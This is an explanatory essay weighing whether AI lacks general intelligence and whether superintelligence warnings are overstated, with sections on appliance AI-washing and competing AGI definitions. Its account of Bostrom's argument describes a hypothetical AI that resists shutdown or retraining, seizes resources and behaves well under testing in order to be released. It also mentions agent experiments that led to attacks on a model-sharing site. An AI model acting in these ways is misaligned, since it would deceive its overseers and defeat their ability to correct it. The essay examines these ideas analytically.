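# Does AI Fall Short of General Intelligence, and Are Warnings of Superintelligence Overstated?

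## What are narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, and what do the warnings claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. The term also refers to the machines themselves. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have hoped to build a machine with the whole range of human intelligence. A smaller group fears that such a machine would soon far surpass people, who would then lose control of it, perhaps with fatal results. Sceptics answer that today's AI lacks general intelligence and may continue to lack it, so the fear has little basis. Their answer combines claims of very different strength, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

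### Breadth and level

Narrow AI performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of things they can do or learn. Like a good new employee, it would be able to draft a contract, work out an unfamiliar accounts program, notice that a customer is upset, and move to a different job next year. Definitions of AGI differ, and whether any present system qualifies depends heavily on which one is used. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Nobody has built one, but a single such system would outdo the best mathematicians at proofs, the best engineers at design and the best diplomats at persuasion.

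In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate AI systems separately for breadth, meaning how many kinds of task they can handle, and level, meaning how well they do those tasks compared with people who have the relevant skill. The levels run from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than everyone). The chess engine Stockfish is at the top for level but at the bottom for breadth, while superintelligence would be at the top of both. A system can also be broad and mediocre, which is how Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023, though that rating is now dated.

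*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) recounts that several experts in the late 1950s thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought, because they assumed that great chess needed abstract concepts, flexible planning and perhaps some model of the opponent's mind. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors. Sceptics have since drawn on the lesson that excellence at one task is poor evidence of broad ability. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a clear trend away from specialists like Deep Blue and towards flexible, general systems.

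### How a language model works

Most of those general systems are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called "weights". Developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and have it predict the next fragment of a word. When it guesses wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more probable. The network picks up patterns such as the rules of French grammar and the names of the bones because they improve its predictions, without anyone programming them in. In a second stage, called post-training, developers train the network further on example answers, people's ratings of its replies and problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions and works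 through problems in steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing time when the models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

A model of this kind only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers place it inside another program that acts on the text. A user sets a goal, such as repairing a fault in some software. The model writes a command, the surrounding program carries it out, and the result (an error message, say, or the contents of a web page) goes back to the model as new text, which it uses to write the next command. The loop continues until the job is done or the budget runs out. The weights normally stay the same throughout, so anything the agent finds out is kept only in that running text or in notes it has saved. Agents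 matter to the argument about danger because an agent with a browser, a code editor and a payment card can act directly, without relying on somebody else to act on its answers.

### The warning argument

The case for worry goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet Good also claimed that human survival depends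 on building such a machine early, according to the quotations collected by organism.earth.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote a whole book about the proviso. Put together with Good's reasoning, and with the claims about timing that later writers have added, the argument has five premises:

1. Machines can reach general intelligence.
2. Present methods, or their near successors, will get there soon.
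3. Such machines will improve AI until it far exceeds us.
4. Their goals may conflict with ours, and they may resist correction.
5. They will have the means to prevail.

Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence, meaning that it could happen unless somebody takes special care to prevent it and succeeds. He uses "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have held.

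Premise 3 is Good's step. Models of self-improvement differ on how fast the improvement would go and whether it would fizzle out. Premise 4 does not require the machine to turn wicked, though newcomers tend to find it the strangest premise because it sounds as if it does. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses that support the premise without assuming wickedness. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not share the aims of clever and kindly people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. Bostrom's example in the later book is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire resources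 without limit. It would calculate no digits if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it also has a reason to prevent both. Humans might get in its way, and they use materials that could go into computers.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" argument is that testing may not expose such a machine. While a machine is weak, good behaviour serves almost any goal it might have, because good behaviour gets it released. A safe system and a sufficiently shrewd dangerous one could therefore have the same spotless test record. If Bostrom is right, testing is less useful as a safety measure, though it is the most natural one. Premise 4 also becomes hard to refute, because no amount of good behaviour from a machine capable of such planning would be strong evidence against it, and sceptics can reasonably be uncomfortable with that.

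The central idea in premise 5 is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop whoever has it. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might well gain one. He compared our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although humans did not gain that power through physical strength.

Bostrom does not rely on premise 2, and states in the preface that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near. Bostrom thought that the expert surveys of the time gave too little weight to late dates, and that a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI still being absent in 2075, or even 2100, was too low. The urgent warnings came later. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) identifies two 2025 publications as the leading examples: the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the book *If Anyone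 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Without premise 2, the argument still concludes in catastrophe but doesn't say when. The timing matters a good deal for what anyone should do this year, and rather less for whether the danger is real.

The conclusion requires all the other premises to be true, so small doubts about each can make it much less likely. If, for illustration, someone gives each of the five an 80 per cent chance of being true once the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A sceptic can fairly point out that the result is unlikely even though each step is likely, while someone who worries can just as fairly reply that a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is appalling. Bostrom held that even a moderately small probability would call for the utmost seriousness. Two people may therefore agree on every probability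 and still disagree about whether the warnings are overstated.

### Four kinds of doubt

Sceptics make at least four separate claims: that AI has not reached general intelligence yet, that current methods will not get it there, that no method ever will, and that catastrophe would not follow even if it did. Some sceptics dismiss superintelligence as fantasy because chatbots still make silly mistakes, which is an error because those mistakes are evidence only about present systems. People who warn about superintelligence make a similar error when they treat a record score on a test as evidence that machines will have hostile goals.

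"Not yet" is the mildest objection, and it disputes the word "soon" in premise 2. El Louadi argues it fairly combatively. The paper searches the record from 2023 to 2025 for what the warnings require, and reports no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions) that resists repair. These findings also bear on premises 3 and 4, but only as claims about what has not happened so far. El Louadi considers superintelligent misalignment speculative and at least five to ten years off, but does not call it impossible. Because the argument rests on what nobody has observed, it has to be checked against new evidence, and the paper's observations stop in November 2025.

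Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that some leaders of the top AI companies expect it within one to four years. In the largest survey of AI researchers, taken in 2023, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median moved to 2116 when the question was about the full automation of labour. A person could accept any of these dates and still be very worried, as Bostrom was when he wrote *Superintelligence* in 2014, even though he expected a long wait.

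The second claim, "not by this method", also denies premise 2, but on different grounds. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that scaling up language models will come nowhere near superintelligence and that many key technical innovations are still missing. This claim about method doesn't settle the timing, since language models might be the right method and still need thirty years of work, or they might fail while someone finds a better method next spring. Newport takes no side on premise 1, saying that nobody knows whether such machines are possible. He dismisses premise 3 as an old futurist trope that spares people the technical details. Yet he wants outside intervention in the leading companies, because he thinks their pursuit of superintelligence makes them reckless. His example is the summer of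 2026, when OpenAI's experiments with hacking agents led to attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of that sort, but not extinction.

The "never" claim rejects premise 1, and if it is right, the later premises no longer apply. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, not just distant or difficult. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, that human intelligence comes from a complex system (a living body in a natural and social world), and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do. They are strict materialists, so their argument does not rely on a soul or anything else non-physical. If AGI can never be built, then it will not arrive soon or come from language models, so "never" implies both of the milder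 claims. They do not imply "never", though, and even good evidence that today's models fall short does not help establish it. An impossibility argument has to hold against every method anyone might ever invent, which is much more than Newport has to show.

Lastly, one can expect machines to become very capable and still deny that disaster follows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than at the time of writing, people and organisations remain in charge of it, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. They treat AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly, however capable those methods are. They mainly dispute premises 4 and 5, but they also reject the fast version of premise 3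 and call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. Their argument doesn't require a view on whether progress in language models will stall. They present this future as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, which leaves room for the worse outcomes Bostrom was writing about. The practical disagreement is over what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

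## What does the "AI" label on a fridge or washing machine tell you?

All four doubts concern the most capable AI that exists or might one day exist, but manufacturers now also put the "AI" label on washing machines, fridges and vacuum cleaners. A shopper would be wrong to conclude from the shared label that a washing machine is more intelligent than it seems, or that the fear of a system that might escape human control is less serious than it sounds. To see why, it helps to start with how the washing machine works.

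### Inside an "AI" washing machine

Samsung's washing machines have a feature called AI Wash. The company says it detects the fabric's weight and softness, keeps monitoring how dirty the load is, and adjusts the water, the detergent and the times for soaking, rinsing and spinning. A simple machine could do much of this as follows (the figures are invented).

The motor gives the drum a few short turns. A heavy load takes more effort to move, so the current the motor draws gives an estimate of the weight. Once the water is in, a small lamp shines through it onto a light sensor, which receives less light when the water is murkier. The controller, a cheap chip, now has two numbers, such as a weight of 4 kilograms and a dirt reading of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (clear) to 1 (opaque).

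The chip then has to turn those readings into settings. An engineer may have written the answers into a table in advance, with an entry of 50 minutes for any load of 3 to 5 kilograms and a dirt reading above 0.5. Alternatively, the manufacturer can run thousands of test washes, record how long each load took to come clean, and have a program find the formula that best fits the records. The formula might be:

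minutes = 20 + 5 × weight + 15 × dirt

For this load the formula gives 20 + 20 + 9, or 49 minutes, which is one minute less than the table gives and a difference the owner would be unlikely to notice. A small neural network would do the same job with more numbers, and could capture effects that a straight-line formula misses. Whichever method sets the time, the chip then opens the valves, releases the detergent and starts the timer. Between the table and the formula, only the formula involves machine learning, because its numbers were fitted to data, while an engineer chose those in the table.

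Some manufacturers seem to use data on a large scale. The Asia Business Daily's *[Asia Top Brand] AI Washing Machine with Habit and Pattern Customized Service*, a promotional article from 2020, says that the "Grande AI" washer had learned in advance from more than 130 million records of washing and drying. Its "AI Habit Memory" displays the user's favourite programmes in order of use, which would require only a counter for each programme.

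Samsung applies the label freely too. Its guide to "AI-driven features" includes QuickDrive, which it describes as a combination of powerful jets and a special drum design. The guide also includes AI Eco Bubble, which mixes detergent with water to make foam before the main wash. Samsung says in a footnote that AI Wash uses "an AI-created algorithm". That could mean that the machine runs a trained model, or that it follows a rule that AI helped to design in the laboratory.

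The appliances can also learn after they are sold. Samsung's *What are Bespoke AI home appliances* says that its washers analyse the last ten cycles and adjust the water and detergent accordingly. This learning only affects how the machine washes. It uses the weight of the load and the murkiness of the water to set the amount of water and the length of the wash. It can't explain how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, because it has no way to receive the question or give an answer. Another ten million washes might improve the numbers in its formula, but they would not enable it to do a second task.

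The "AI" label on a fridge can cover very different technologies. A Bespoke AI fridge switches between cooling sources to save energy when there is less food inside, which is a refined version of what a thermostat does. It also helps to sort the food into categories. If it uses a camera for this, it needs an image recogniser trained by machine learning, which is well beyond any thermostat. The recogniser is still narrow AI, because being able to tell a lettuce from a cabbage doesn't enable it to read a recipe.

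Before "AI", the fashionable label on washing machines was "fuzzy logic". Matsushita (now Panasonic) and other Japanese companies advertised it from about 1990, using a method that the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. Fuzzy logic lets a load belong partly to two categories, so a 5-kilogram load can be "medium" to degree 0.5 and "heavy" to degree 0.5. If the rule for medium loads is 40 minutes and the rule for heavy ones is 60, the machine blends them: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes. The wash time then rises smoothly with the load instead of jumping at a boundary. Engineers usually wrote such rules by hand, whereas a modern machine may use numbers learned from data. But both kinds of machine turn a few sensor readings into a few settings, so the new label need not mean a comparable change in how the machine works.

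Unlike all these machines, a language model takes in and produces text, and people can describe an enormous number of tasks in text. The same weights can therefore translate a letter, explain a tax form and find the fault in a program. A language model could even run the washing machine if a surrounding program sent it "cotton, 4 kg, dirt 0.6" and carried out whatever settings came back, though it would use far more computation than the formula to arrive at 49 minutes. But no adjustment to the formula's three numbers would enable it to translate the letter.

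### AI washing and the regulators

AI washing means selling a product as AI when it contains very little or none. Lawyers often use the term more broadly. *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any overstatement of how a company uses AI.

Between May and July 2025, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission searched Naver, Coupang and other large marketplaces for misleading advertisements for appliances and electronics. It found 20 suspected cases, and many of the advertisements described simple sensor-based automation as AI, according to MLex's *South Korean watchdog finds 20 suspect 'AI' ads, guidance coming next year* (2025). The law firm Shin & Kim's note on Korean advertising rules, *공정거래 관점에서 본 ｢추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침」개정안 행정예고* (2026), reports that in 19 cases the seller had used the name AI for something that hardly qualified, or had exaggerated what it did. In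 the other case, the seller had not made clear the conditions and limits of an AI function. The sellers voluntarily corrected or deleted the advertisements, so these remained suspected cases. We can't tell how common the practice is without knowing how many advertisements the commission checked.

The commission promised a guideline for 2026 and published a draft on 22 October. Under the draft, simple sensor control and responses under fixed rules are hard to regard as AI, while a function that learns or infers may qualify, according to 양 (2026) in *무늬만 AI 제품, 부당광고 될 수도…공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 기준 마련* (Herald Business). 류 (2026) adds in *공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 광고 기준 마련…가상후기·딥페이크도 판단 대상* (ZDNet Korea) that the commission would look at whether learning, inference or judgement actually contributes to what the product does, and that merely including the technology would not be enough.

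This is a sensible test, but it is awkward to apply to the washing machine. The table of wash times fails, while the fitted formula probably passes, because engineers use "inference" for running any trained model, even one that only multiplies and adds a few numbers. Of two machines whose wash times differ by a minute, one could therefore pass and the other fail. The test also doesn't measure breadth, so a washer can pass it and still be as narrow as the fuzzy-logic machine of 1990.

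The draft also covers products that do use AI but whose advertisements leave out its limits. If a robot vacuum cleaner recognises objects only when it is connected to an app, the advertisement should say so, and also mention that the machine may miss thin cables or socks. The guideline will not be legally binding, and failing its checklist does not by itself break the law. The commission took comments until 11 November and planned to settle the final text after consulting other ministries.

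A separate Korean rule has more force. Since 3 September 2026, companies that make AI-based performance claims in product advertisements have had to hold evidence for them (김, *AI 성능 광고하려면 실증자료 갖춰야…공정위, 실증고시 개정 시행*, 2026). The proposal for the rule gives "safer through artificial intelligence (AI) technology" as an example of a claim that would need support (Chambers, *KFTC amends regulations and guidelines on AI related advertising*, 2026). Under the proposal, a company normally has 15 days to produce its evidence when the commission asks. If it misses the deadline and keeps running the advertisement, the commission can order it to stop.

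The commission's case against Apple is larger, and it concerns when features would be available rather than whether they were AI. Investigators accuse the company of advertising nine Apple Intelligence features for the iPhone 16 without properly disclosing how uncertain their availability was, according to Lee (2026), in *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads*. Apple advertised that a Korean version of Siri that understood a user's personal context would arrive in early April 2025, but it became available in October 2026. The investigators have recommended a fine, which could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million), but the commission has not ruled and Apple still has the right to respond.

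In the United States, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the advertising industry, reviewed Samsung's claims about its Bespoke refrigerators. *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (BBB National Programs, 2025) reports that during the inquiry Samsung agreed to stop implying that refrigerators with "smart" features, such as a connection to a phone app, are the same as those with AI features. The division therefore did not rule on that point. It did find good support for Samsung's claim that AI Energy Mode cuts energy use by up to 10 per cent, but asked the company to make clear that buyers need the app for the additional savings. A vague label can thus accompany a real benefit, but the energy saving is more useful than the label to someone who wants a lower electricity bill.

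The US Federal Trade Commission has mostly pursued bolder claims than an "AI" label on an appliance. In August 2025 it brought a case against Air AI, which sold business coaching and support, alleging that the company had deceived customers by saying, among other things, that its AI tool could work autonomously and let them replace employees or avoid hiring them, according to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025). In *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the law firm counted thirteen AI-washing cases filed by the commission from 2024 to late May 2026. Seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, also saw scrutiny increasing from federal regulators and the industry's own bodies.

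The allegation against Air AI involves a broader promise than the Korean complaints about sensors do. A company that promises its product can replace employees is promising much of the breadth that defines AGI, whether or not the product has it.

### Does the label sell?

Sellers presumably use the label because they expect it to help sell the product, and there is some evidence that it could. In a consumer survey that Korea's Fair Trade Commission reported in November 2025, 57.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for a product with AI technology than for an ordinary one. On average, they would pay about 21 per cent more, according to 양. That would add about 210,000 won to the price of a million-won washing machine, even though the AI feature might be only a table of wash times.

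By contrast, experiments led from Washington State University found that mentioning AI can put buyers off. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions*, surveyed more than 1,000 adults in the United States. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the words "artificial intelligence". Those who saw the words were less inclined to buy. The researchers found the same effect across eight categories of products and services, and it was stronger where a bad purchase would be risky, as with medical devices or financial services. They attribute this to emotional trust, which fell when AI was mentioned, and lower trust went with a weaker intention to buy.

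The two results conflict less than they seem to. Respondents to the Korean survey said what they would pay for AI technology, a question that invites them to imagine the technology does something useful. The American experiments changed only the wording of otherwise identical descriptions, so they are better evidence of the wording's effect. They were also run in a different country and at least a year earlier, and attitudes may have shifted since. Neither study measured actual purchases. The label may attract some buyers and repel others, or it may help sell washing machines but not medical devices.

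### One name for many machines

The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term for a grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start. In her account, the four wanted a single name for a varied set of problems, from programming languages to artificial neurons, and one that would set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

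Today the term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender says "these are all separate systems", each built for its purpose, even where some of them share components. Her central argument is that people who hear one name for all of them tend to suppose it refers to one thing. A single system that could do all these tasks would have to be remarkably flexible, much as a person is. People therefore get the impression of general intelligence by adding up the achievements of programs that cannot do one another's jobs.

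This account of the label is convincing. A shopper who has read that AI finds new drugs, and then sees "AI" on a washing machine, may give the machine some of the credit, even if the retailer has said nothing false. The argument also explains how the label blurs the difference between narrow and general capability, since the label names no task. A buyer can tell from "chess program" what the product does and, by implication, what it doesn't do, but can't tell either from "AI".

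The reply is that large language models, one of the items on Bender's list, no longer fit the argument well. She classes them as "synthetic media generating machines", alongside image and video generators. But a single language model translates, summarises, writes software and solves mathematical problems, all with the same weights, so its range doesn't come from adding up the achievements of separate systems.

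Bender separates three things that researchers mean by "generalization", and her distinctions help show how far this reply goes. A system may work on new data of the kind it was built for, as when a face matcher works on photographs that weren't in its training data. An algorithm may be reusable, so that developers can train it once on faces and again on X-rays, producing two specialised systems. Or researchers may want a program that could learn as flexibly as people do, an ambition she regards as a source of bad science and social harm. A language model goes beyond the reusable algorithm, because a single trained system handles many tasks, but that doesn't establish that it learns as flexibly as a person. Bender also objects that researchers have treated huge datasets and varied collections of tests as stand-ins for generality, and the same objection applies to a list of things a chatbot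 can do.

So the reply shows that not everything called AI is a single-purpose tool, but it doesn't show how general the broad systems are. Bender could still say, correctly, that a language model's only purpose is to produce text. But people do so much work by producing text that this is no longer much of an argument against the model's breadth.

A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI of every kind "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'*. Legal definitions of AI tend to be broad. The one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Read literally, it covers the washing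 machine's formula, which predicts how long a load needs.

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does not exist yet, but an agency may already be using superintelligence in the new official sense to sort its mail. The order renamed existing systems without changing what they can do. An agency could therefore truthfully report that it has used Super Intelligence for years without incident, and a hurried reader might take that as reassurance about the machines Bostrom feared. Another reader might dismiss a warning about superintelligence, thinking it refers to spam filters.

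### Two bad inferences

A washing machine that is accurately said to "learn the user's habits" may only be keeping a running average of ten washes. Such phrases, like the "AI" label itself, can lead shoppers to believe that the appliance thinks about the laundry and what would be best for it. Philosophers disagree about what thinking is, but shoppers don't need to settle that. They only need to ask what information the appliance takes in, what outputs it can produce, and whether practice at one task helps it with any other.

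The "AI" label is weak evidence that a product contains a broad AI system. Suppose that one product in 10,000 contains such a system, and that sellers put the label on all of those and on half of all other products. A shopper who sees the label should then raise their estimate of the chance that the product contains a broad system to about one in 5,000. If sellers labeled every product, the estimate should not change. Rules like Korea's could make the label more informative about whether a product uses machine learning, but they would do little to separate broad systems from narrow ones, because nearly every appliance that qualifies would still use a narrow system.

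A misleading "AI" label on a washing machine is no evidence against the leading language models either. Sceptics find this inference more appealing than the opposite one, reasoning that if "AI" is a sales word for a sensor and a timer, it is probably a sales word for language models too. But the two products have little in common apart from the name. Finding that an appliance's label is misleading involves no test of a language model, so it can't show that language models lack general intelligence, and it certainly can't show that no machine will ever have it.

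A more careful sceptic might say that AI washing shows that the industry tends to exaggerate, so people should discount what AI companies say about their own models. This is partly right, and the problem goes beyond appliances, since the cases against Apple and Air AI concern software that its makers presented as capable and flexible. But giving a seller's claim less weight doesn't mean believing the reverse. Some claims are also easier for buyers to check than others. The owner of a washing machine can't easily find out whether a fitted formula or a table chose the 49 minutes, whereas anyone with a language model can give it a letter to translate, a program to repair and a contract to summarise, and look at the results.

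## Do today's best systems count as general intelligence?

If a language model does well on a letter, a program and a contract, that is good evidence that it is broad, but not yet that it counts as AGI. Published definitions of AGI differ on what a machine has to do, how well it has to do it, and whether learning matters more than performance. These differences are easier to see when all the definitions are applied to one system. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a suitable example because it is among the strongest public models and one of its first reviewers asked outright whether it is AGI.

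### Two scales without a pass mark

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the most mathematical definition. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, including a person or a chess computer. An environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number for how well things are going. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

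The formal definition adds up an agent's success over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
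- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the final score, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well on average.

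Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It gets nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and so adds little to the sum, and Deep Blue gets hardly any reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, picks the best-looking one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

Fable 5.2 would almost certainly score far above Deep Blue, because it can handle many more kinds of task. But the scale has no point at which general intelligence begins. Nobody can calculate an exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. For the same reason, nobody knows what a person would score.

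François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different measure in 2019. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). The measure takes account of priors (what was built into the system at the start), experience (how much it practised) and generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from the practice). If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal.

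Chollet's tests give a system puzzles it has not seen before. On one version, ARC-AGI-3, two earlier models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5.2 is newer and stronger. Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes it controlling robots in tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, so it probably copes with unfamiliar puzzles better than those two did. However, Chollet's definition also takes earlier experience into account, and developers train such models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. By that definition, Fable 5.2 is highly skilled but learns much less efficiently than a child. Chollet's measure has no pass mark, so it can compare Fable 5.2 with other learners but cannot settle whether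 it counts as general intelligence.

### Three definitions with people as the yardstick

The grid of breadth and level that Morris and colleagues drew up gives a graded answer. A system counts as "Competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled adult across most of a wide range of tasks. They placed the chatbots they rated in 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging AGI", as Bakshi (2026) recounts in *What General Intelligence Requires*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead reports that they gave those models no level of AGI. That is a misreading, but an easy one to make, because most people use "AGI" for something a machine either is or isn't.

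In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, takes AGI to mean an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His definition roughly matches the "competent" square of the grid, since being as good as most experts is close to being past the 50th percentile of skilled adults. If he is right, Fable 5.2 is just below Competent AGI.

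*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for general intelligence at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. Each broad ability is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, include 4 for working out a hidden rule from examples and 1 for adapting when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". Evaluators judge by hand whether a system can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time.

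| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

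The total depends a good deal on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. That would be a reason to multiply the scores, which would give GPT-5 a zero. They add the scores instead, but warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores. In their view, a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

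They also concede that a score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would lose points on these, so a machine could fall short of AGI on this scale by missing the same questions they do.

A more basic worry is that tests built for people may not measure the same thing in machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that such tests rest on the assumption that the person taking them hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. Skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but it may not in language models. This objection casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones, so it is a reason to question GPT-5's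 full marks in mathematics but hardly its zero for memory.

No newer scores seem to have come out. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any verdict on Fable 5.2 is an estimate. It would surely score above 57, but a model that still scores zero for long-term memory storage can't exceed 90. It is unclear whether saved notes count as memory. One sample question asks the system to recall a grocery list, which an assistant with a notes file could do. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss similar workarounds, such as giving the model a very long running text, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a related gap, that the definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Fable 5.2 fails on a strict reading of the definition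 and probably on a generous one too, because a pass requires full marks in all ten abilities.

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard because the system has to beat people, with little supervision, at most paid work, which includes nursing and plumbing. Mollick deliberately left physical work and dealing with people out of his own definition, and says that most jobs involve much more than using a computer. He also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need only twenty minutes of his time a month. It came up with a plausible one, but he stopped the experiment before it could trade, and concluded that AI probably can't yet run a business consistently on its own. Fable 5.2 is therefore not AGI by OpenAI's definition, and this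 is the clearest "no" of the five.

Profit is a poor substitute for that definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

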